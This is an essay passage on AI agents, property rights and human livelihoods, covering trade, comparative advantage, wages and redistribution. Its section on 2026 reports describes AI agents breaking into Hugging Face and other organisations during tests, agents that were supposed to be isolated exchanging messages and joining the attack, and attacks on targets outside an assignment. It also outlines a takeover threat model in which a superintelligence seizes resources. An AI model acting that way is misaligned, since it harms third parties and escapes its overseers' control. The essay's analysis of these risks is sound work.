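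Peace also depends on how patient the agents are. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later income less, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of deals needed. But if each deal is worth only w times as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth no more than 3/(1 − w), which exceeds 5,000 only if w is above 0.9994. With one deal a year, hardly anyone is that patient. With one deal a day, an agent only has to value income a year from now at about 80% of income today. Peace is therefore far more stable when trade is frequent than when it is occasional.

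Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade makes peace more likely. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded with each other in the past. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. Part of the effect might not carry over to software, because people get to know their trading partners and may come to like them.

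Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems some human rights, but not rights to self-improvement, comprehensive privacy or unsupervised copying. Any of these could let AI systems gain power quickly or in secret, and people who expected that might attack while they still could.

The proposal also has a drawback that the two-player model can't capture. An AI system that trades well will accumulate property, which it could use to become stronger. In the worked example, an agent that owns more has more to lose from a fight, which favours peace. But if its purchases also raise b, it can extort a larger payment from its neighbours.

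### Agents that need neither trade nor law

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the premises of all these arguments. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligent AI would have strange goals that nobody chose, and that keeping people alive and happy would almost never be the best way to achieve them. Once it could build and run its own machines, it would not need human workers or trading partners. It would still have a reason to take the energy and materials that people depend on, even if it didn't hate anyone.

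In the example of Ada's field, the cost of seizing it falls to almost nothing and no court can collect a fine, so the agent takes the field whatever price she asks.

Salib and Goldstein largely agree about that case. They propose their scheme for AI systems of moderate power, which might escape human control but would run a real risk in an all-out conflict. They accept that a system strong enough to overpower humanity reliably might need nothing from people, and that their scheme fails if people have nothing left to offer. They think this point could be far off, because even a much more capable system can gain from hiring people when it has better uses for its own time or hardware. Nobody knows how long AI systems will stay in the middle range, and the disagreement is mostly about that.

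Barnett answers that people would become less of an obstacle to AIs as they became weaker. Modern states could easily wipe out the remaining hunter-gatherers but have little reason to, because hunter-gatherers don't control anything that matters to those states. This addresses the worry that AIs would attack people in self-defence, but Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly worried about resources. People clear forests even though the animals living there don't threaten their plans. Barnett replies that people, unlike animals, can negotiate and sign contracts, and might use technology to keep up with AI.

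Others hope that people's share of a vast future economy would be too small to be worth taking. Yudkowsky has replied elsewhere that a billionaire doesn't give a stranger $77 just because he would never miss it. This is a good argument against relying on charity, but a weaker one against expecting property to be respected, because billionaires don't generally rob strangers of $77 either. That restraint may depend, though, on police and courts that are much stronger than any billionaire.

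Hanson hopes that other AI systems would enforce the law. If they use the same laws among themselves as with people, an agent that robbed Ada would be breaking a rule that stronger systems rely on. Barnett adds that today's strong systems may expect newer ones to overtake them, which would give them a reason to support a rule that protects the weak.

Respect for property and contracts requires AI systems to want law. The abstract of *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a 2024 University of Oxford lecture, argues that people value the rule of law because they have limited memory and attention, tend to be biased, and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limits would have less reason to value it, and might instead settle each dispute on its merits or bargain directly.

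Some reasons for law would remain. Two brilliant agents with different goals could still want the same power station, and fighting over it would waste resources. But a rule could settle their dispute without protecting Ada. Hume thought rules of property extend only as far as they are useful to those who keep them, and agents that can tell people and software apart could easily leave people out. Hanson's argument is stronger if human and AI property are so entangled that nobody can attack one without damaging the other. For example, if people and AI agents own shares in the same companies, and the same courts and registers record who owns what, an agent that corrupts a register to rob people also puts other agents' holdings in doubt.

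### What agents did in 2026

By 2026, there was some evidence about whether AI agents stay within limits when crossing them would help with a task. The best-known case is the July break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that many of them had joined the attack.

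Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour in a simulation. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. The testers had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block hacking.

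These were tests of hacking, so the agents' job was already to break into things, and some may have misjudged where the exercise ended. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent with an ordinary task, such as buying groceries, would steal. The cases that reached the news also don't show how many other agents stayed within their limits.

The agents also had nothing to gain from restraint. They owned no property, expected no future deals with Hugging Face, and couldn't offer to pay for what they wanted. Their situation matches the version of Salib and Goldstein's game without contract rights, so their behaviour is no evidence that contract rights would fail.

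The cases weaken the assumption that an agent will treat a boundary as binding because its owner meant it to. They also show that large numbers of agents can work together without permission, and a group can seize property that a single agent can't. A firm that lets agents into its market would be unwise to rely on their voluntary restraint to protect its customers' money.

Neither market experiments such as *Economy of Minds* nor the hacking tests show when an agent would choose to buy rather than steal, because agents in the first had no way to steal and agents in the second had no way to buy. A more informative experiment would give the same agent both options, then vary the price and the chance of getting caught to see when it switched from buying to stealing.

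## Would people still earn a living

An AI agent that never steals will still pay people only for things it wants. Most people own little besides their ability to work, so what they can buy depends on what others will pay for that work. Adam Smith assumed that customers have something to offer in exchange, and his one exception was the beggar, who lived on charity. If AI agents can do every job better than people, even honest and competitive markets might leave many people in the beggar's position.

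### Why the better worker still trades

The usual argument that people would still earn a living is based on comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a product if she gives up less of other products to make it than someone else would, even if that person makes it faster.

Suppose an AI agent can draft 10 contracts or translate 4 documents in an hour, while Ada can draft 1 contract or translate 2 documents. The agent is faster at both, but in the time it takes to translate one document it could draft 2.5 contracts, while Ada could draft only half a contract in the time she takes. If they swap one translation for one contract, Ada can translate for an hour and end up with one of each, which would have taken her an hour and a half alone. The agent also gains, because it spends 6 minutes drafting a contract instead of 15 translating a document.

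Both sides can gain from a trade like this unless one side is better at everything by exactly the same proportion. The theory does not predict how much Ada earns from it.

### The price of a copy

Suppose anybody can run another copy of the agent for $0.50 an hour. A copy translates twice as fast as Ada, so no employer would pay her more than $0.25 an hour to translate. A copy drafts contracts ten times as fast as she does, so she could earn at most $0.05 an hour from contract work. Ada therefore translates because that is her comparative advantage, but the price of a copy limits her wage.

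Her wage of 25 cents an hour buys five contracts at 5 cents each, when she could have drafted only one herself in that time. But a ten-hour day earns her $2.50, and if a day's food costs $4, she can't live on that. She still gains from trade, since $2.50 is better than nothing. A minimum wage of $10 wouldn't help her, because employers would run copies instead.

### If computing power stays scarce

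In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues that the limit on wages could be high. In his example, a certain amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value in an hour doing a doctor's work or $2,000 doing an electrical engineer's, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering to get $1,000 of medicine, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, even though she is only a fifth as productive as the AI would be.

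If bidding by other firms raised the rent of a copy to $500 an hour, an employer would pay Ada as much as $250 an hour.

This works because AI needs computing power and people don't. Noah Smith expects computing power to stay scarce, partly because chip factories are expensive. The cost of a factory doubles every four years, according to a rule of thumb called Rock's law. He also argues that no amount of computing power would end the scarcity, since a richer society would find more valuable uses for it.

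The first point is better than the second. If a copy rents for $500 an hour and costs $0.50 to provide, anyone who can will build more computers until rents fall too low to make another one profitable. Growing demand can keep rents high only while construction can't catch up. Am I Stronger Yet?'s *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* argues more generally that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that break down with very capable AI.

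The reply also fails if AI competes with people for something they both need. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they took up urban land and people's time, which became more valuable in other uses once there were cars. Noah Smith thinks people could lose out over energy in a similar way, because the owners of AI might bid up its price until others couldn't afford food. He expects governments to prevent this. When he republished the essay in 2026, he said readers could take it as an argument for a legal limit on the energy and land that data centres use.

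*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Wages end up equal to the value of the computing power needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Yet the paper also concludes that average wages would be higher than before. Labour's share can fall while wages rise if total income grows much faster than wages. For example, if labour starts with 60% of income, and wages double while total income grows a thousandfold, labour's share falls to 0.12%. Some jobs might survive because they aren't important enough to spend computing power on (Fortune, 2026).

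Wages could also rise for a long time and then fall. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers at first do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. Later, computers do most jobs, and wages can fall. Noah Smith describes a model by Korinek and Suh in which wages fall suddenly, when machines take over the last task that only people could do.

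Employment data from 2026 can't rule out that pattern. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, find no widespread job losses, but they do find that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers.

### Workers who can be copied

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that when population can grow faster than output, wages fall to about what people need to survive. Rich countries escaped this because their output grew faster than their population. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expects Malthus's argument to apply again once people can run human minds as software. If a copied mind earns more than it costs to run, somebody will make another, and the extra workers will push wages down until making more copies is no longer profitable. This could happen much faster than in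 human populations, which take generations to adjust, because software can be copied in minutes.

Hanson told Gizmodo that the resulting wage would equal the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training a mind for the job divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two good minds to compete for the work. Suppose the hardware costs $0.40 an hour and the training costs $1 million. If 10,000 copies each work 1,000 hours, training adds $0.10 to the hourly cost of each copy. A person with equally expensive training would need to earn $12.50 an hour over an 80,000-hour career just to pay for it.

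Low wages don't have to make people poor. Hanson expects total wealth to rise, and according to Econlib, he accepts that people might consume well above subsistence even if wages for both humans and robots fell to that level. To do so, they would need income from something other than work.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, consider a harder case, in which people don't own the AI systems. People and autonomous AI agents then compete for resources, which each group uses to produce more of its own kind. Computing power per dollar has doubled roughly every two years, while human biology hardly changes, so AI agents get steadily cheaper to produce relative to people.

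People benefit at first, because AI agents are productive trading partners and mostly buy things like silicon. As the agents multiply, they bid up the price of land and energy. People's costs rise while their wages fall. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that the human population can shrink without anyone starving if many people decide they can't afford the space and education they want for their children.

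Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* also identifies land and energy as the likely long-run limits, since investment can't create more of them. It adds that technical progress could keep wages up for a while.

### Starvation in an efficient market

People can starve in a market that hasn't failed, as Coles and Hammond (1993) show in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*. The standard theory assumes that everybody could survive without trading. Since nobody has to accept a trade that makes them worse off, everybody then survives with trade too. Coles and Hammond drop that assumption and find that the first welfare theorem still holds.

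The main example is a farming economy. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 farmers and 200 units of land. One unit of land and one unit of labour together produce one unit of food. Each farmer can supply 4 units of labour and needs 1 unit of food to live, so the land can feed everyone twice over.

If 80 farmers own 2.5 units of land each, they can supply 320 units of labour, but the land needs only 200. The wage is therefore zero, and the 20 farmers without land can't buy food. If 40 farmers own 5 units each, they need 40 more units of labour than they can supply themselves, which is enough work for ten landless farmers. Competition for those jobs holds pay at the bare minimum. Ten of the 60 landless farmers survive and 50 starve, and nothing in the model determines which ten get the work.

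| Who owns the land | Each owner eats | Landless farmers who survive | Landless farmers who starve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 farmers, 2 units each | 2 | None are landless | None are landless |
| 80 farmers, 2.5 units each | 2.5 | 0 | 20 |
| 40 farmers, 5 units each | 4.75 | 10 | 50 |

All three outcomes are Pareto efficient, because the farmers already use all the land and feeding one more person means taking food from somebody else. Prices work as they should, and no one cheats or holds a monopoly. AI agents could put many people in the position of landless farmers by supplying all the labour that owners want.

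Coles and Hammond also compare remedies. Everyone survives if the land is divided equally, or if a tax on land rents pays for an equal grant to every person. With 80 owners, a 50% tax gives each person 1 unit of food, which keeps the landless alive and leaves each owner with 2.25 units. A food subsidy saves nobody, because the price sellers receive rises by the full amount of the subsidy and buyers pay the same as before. The taxes that finance the subsidy then cancel the sellers' gain. The subsidy result assumes that land and labour combine only in fixed proportions.

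### A claim that superintelligence would be useless

The landless farmers have nothing that the owners want to buy. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) claim in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* that people would be in a similar position relative to much more capable agents, and that the two groups wouldn't trade at all.

In the model, a fixed amount of money circulates. Each agent chooses what fraction to spend on its own products and what fraction on other agents' products, and never changes these fractions. It cares only about its average satisfaction over the very long run. A buyer always gets the same satisfaction from a dollar spent with a particular seller.

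Suppose two agents start with half the money each. An agent gets 1 unit of satisfaction from a dollar spent on its own products and 1.5 from a dollar spent on the other's. If each buys only from the other, each keeps half the money and gets 0.75 per dollar in circulation. But if one starts buying only from itself while the other keeps buying from it, it ends up with all the money and gets 1. The other has the same reason to stop buying, so they don't trade, and each gets only 0.5. Full trade can last only if each agent values the other's products at least twice as much as its own, because half the money spent on the other's products then gives it at least as much satisfaction as all the money spent on its own.

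The result about superintelligence concerns two powerful agents and two people. It assumes that a dollar spent on a powerful agent always buys more than a dollar spent on a person, whoever the buyer is. The powerful agents therefore never buy from people, since their own products are better value and buying those keeps the money among themselves. People would never earn back money they spent on the powerful agents, so in equilibrium they don't buy from them.

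The result doesn't hold when prices are flexible. An example is the earlier case of the agent that drafts contracts and Ada, who translates, if each wants only what the other is comparatively good at making. The table shows what a dollar's worth of working time produces.

| Hourly prices | Translations the agent gets per dollar | Contracts Ada gets per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1 | 4 from itself, 2 from Ada | 1 from herself, 10 from the agent |
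| Agent charges $4.50, Ada charges $1 | 0.89 from itself, 2 from Ada | 1 from herself, 2.22 from the agent |

At equal prices, the agent is better value for both buyers, as the theorem assumes, so Ada and the agent don't trade. If an hour of the agent's time costs between four and five times as much as an hour of Ada's, each gets at least twice as much from the other, and full trade becomes an equilibrium under the paper's rule. Refusing to trade is also an equilibrium, as it always is in this model. But if a copy of the agent costs $0.50 an hour, Ada earns only 10 to 12.5 cents an hour at those relative prices, so she could be unable to afford food even while trading with a superintelligence.

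The assumption of unlimited patience also matters, because an agent that cared mainly about today would buy whatever is better value today, even if it isn't twice as good. Cai and colleagues leave this case and a growing money supply for later work.

Even if the theorem held exactly, people could carry on trading with one another as they did before AI. They would be no poorer as long as they kept their land and energy, but Korinek and Stiglitz expect AI agents to outbid them for both.

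### Redistribute first, then trade

According to the second welfare theorem, markets can reach any efficient outcome from the right endowments. This suggests that a society that prefers the first row of the farming table to the third can help the landless farmers by reassigning land and leaving prices alone.

The proof uses the same geometric argument as the last step of Debreu and Scarf's. If an outcome is efficient, there are prices at which any bundle a person likes better costs more than the one they get in that outcome. If each person's endowment is worth exactly as much as that bundle at those prices, they will choose it.

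The geometric argument requires that people like mixtures at least as much as extremes and that production doesn't get cheaper per unit as output grows. The transfers also have to be lump sums, so nobody can change what they pay or receive by behaving differently. Coles and Hammond prove a version of the result for economies in which not everybody survives.

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that such transfers would supply a missing market. Before anyone knew who would be a worker and who an inventor, everybody would have wanted insurance against machines taking their jobs. Nobody could buy it, because insurers can't write a policy against something that hasn't been invented, and people can't sign contracts before they are born. The first welfare theorem assumes that markets are complete, including markets for this insurance. With complete markets, the winners from AI would already owe payments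 to the losers.

### Living on capital

If work no longer pays, the endowments worth redistributing are land and capital, such as shares in companies. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect capital to replace labour as the source of almost all income. Until now, they argue, capital has needed workers. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so as the rich bought more equipment, its returns fell and wages rose. Once robots can do all the work, extra machines can be used without extra workers, so buying more of them no longer lowers returns and raises wages in this way.

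Income would then depend largely on who owns shares now. Trammell and Patel give figures for American households' ownership of public companies in 2023. The last column shows what each person would receive if all income came from those shares and the average income were $100.

| Group | Share of the stock | Income per person |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | $5,400 |
| Next 9% | 39% | $433 |
| Next 40% | 6% | $15 |
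| Poorest 50% | 1% | $2 |

The economy would have to grow fiftyfold before the average person in the poorest half received $100. Growth alone would give nothing to people who own no shares, who made up 42% of Americans in 2022. About 50% of the poorer half's wealth is in property, mostly their own homes, which aren't used to build robots.

Trammell and Patel also expect the gap to widen. Rich people tend to save more and can make private investments that are closed to others. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which has been to combine imported equipment with underused workers.

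Their remedy is a progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide because investors can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its tax, so she puts all her new investment in the other. With returns of 5% a year, she would have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after about a decade. With returns of 100%, this would take a year at most. The tax would also slow growth by discouraging saving.

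Korinek and Stiglitz think the gains from AI will eventually go to the owners of things people can't produce more of, such as land. They think a government could tax those gains without doing any damage, because land can't move abroad and taxing it doesn't reduce its supply. Trammell and Patel reply that natural resources earn only about 5% of world income today and might not earn much more for a long time.

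That objection is good if the aim is to limit inequality, but weaker if the aim is to keep people fed. If income per person grew to twenty times today's level, 5% of it would fund a grant to everyone equal to today's average income. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) separates Trammell and Patel's prediction that labour's share will fall to zero from their claim that a global capital tax would then be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Someone who accepts both can still think a modest tax would prevent poverty.

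### Keeping what people own

People would also have to keep their endowments. Korinek and Stiglitz expect them to be tempted to sell, because AI agents may be more patient and earn higher returns from land, and so may outbid other people for it. They suggest either forbidding such sales and giving people permanent rights to use energy, or giving people a regular income that keeps pace with the prices of land and energy. Any of these measures would need a government able to enforce it against AI agents competing for the same resources.

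Owning companies doesn't give people a living if they can't collect what the companies earn. In Ely and Szentes's model, people own all the firms and still consume nothing, because the machines use their whole output to copy themselves. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz makes the related complaint that Trammell and Patel implicitly assume the world will go on supporting human life.

Trammell and Patel discuss whether people with no economic role would keep their political power. According to one account of democracy, factory owners and governments had to share power because they needed workers who could organise. On that account, people would lose their votes, and then their grants, once nobody needed their work. Trammell and Patel answer that power can also come from the ability to destroy things, which could remain widespread. They add that societies would have to find deliberate ways to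 keep power widely shared, just as people had to start going to the gym to stay fit after physical labour declined.

A reader who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that threats such as engineered viruses are far more dangerous to people than to a state run by machines. Such a state might even treat a large, free population as a risk to reduce. He also expects AI systems to end up owning most capital, because they would understand new kinds of investment better than people.

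His reply to the point about destruction is convincing, because a threat that mostly harms other people is a poor way to protect their property. His prediction about ownership is less certain, because a law could stop AI systems from owning capital, and people still run governments. Redistribution would probably be easier to secure while they do, since a government that tried to take back people's shares or land would need many of those people to cooperate.
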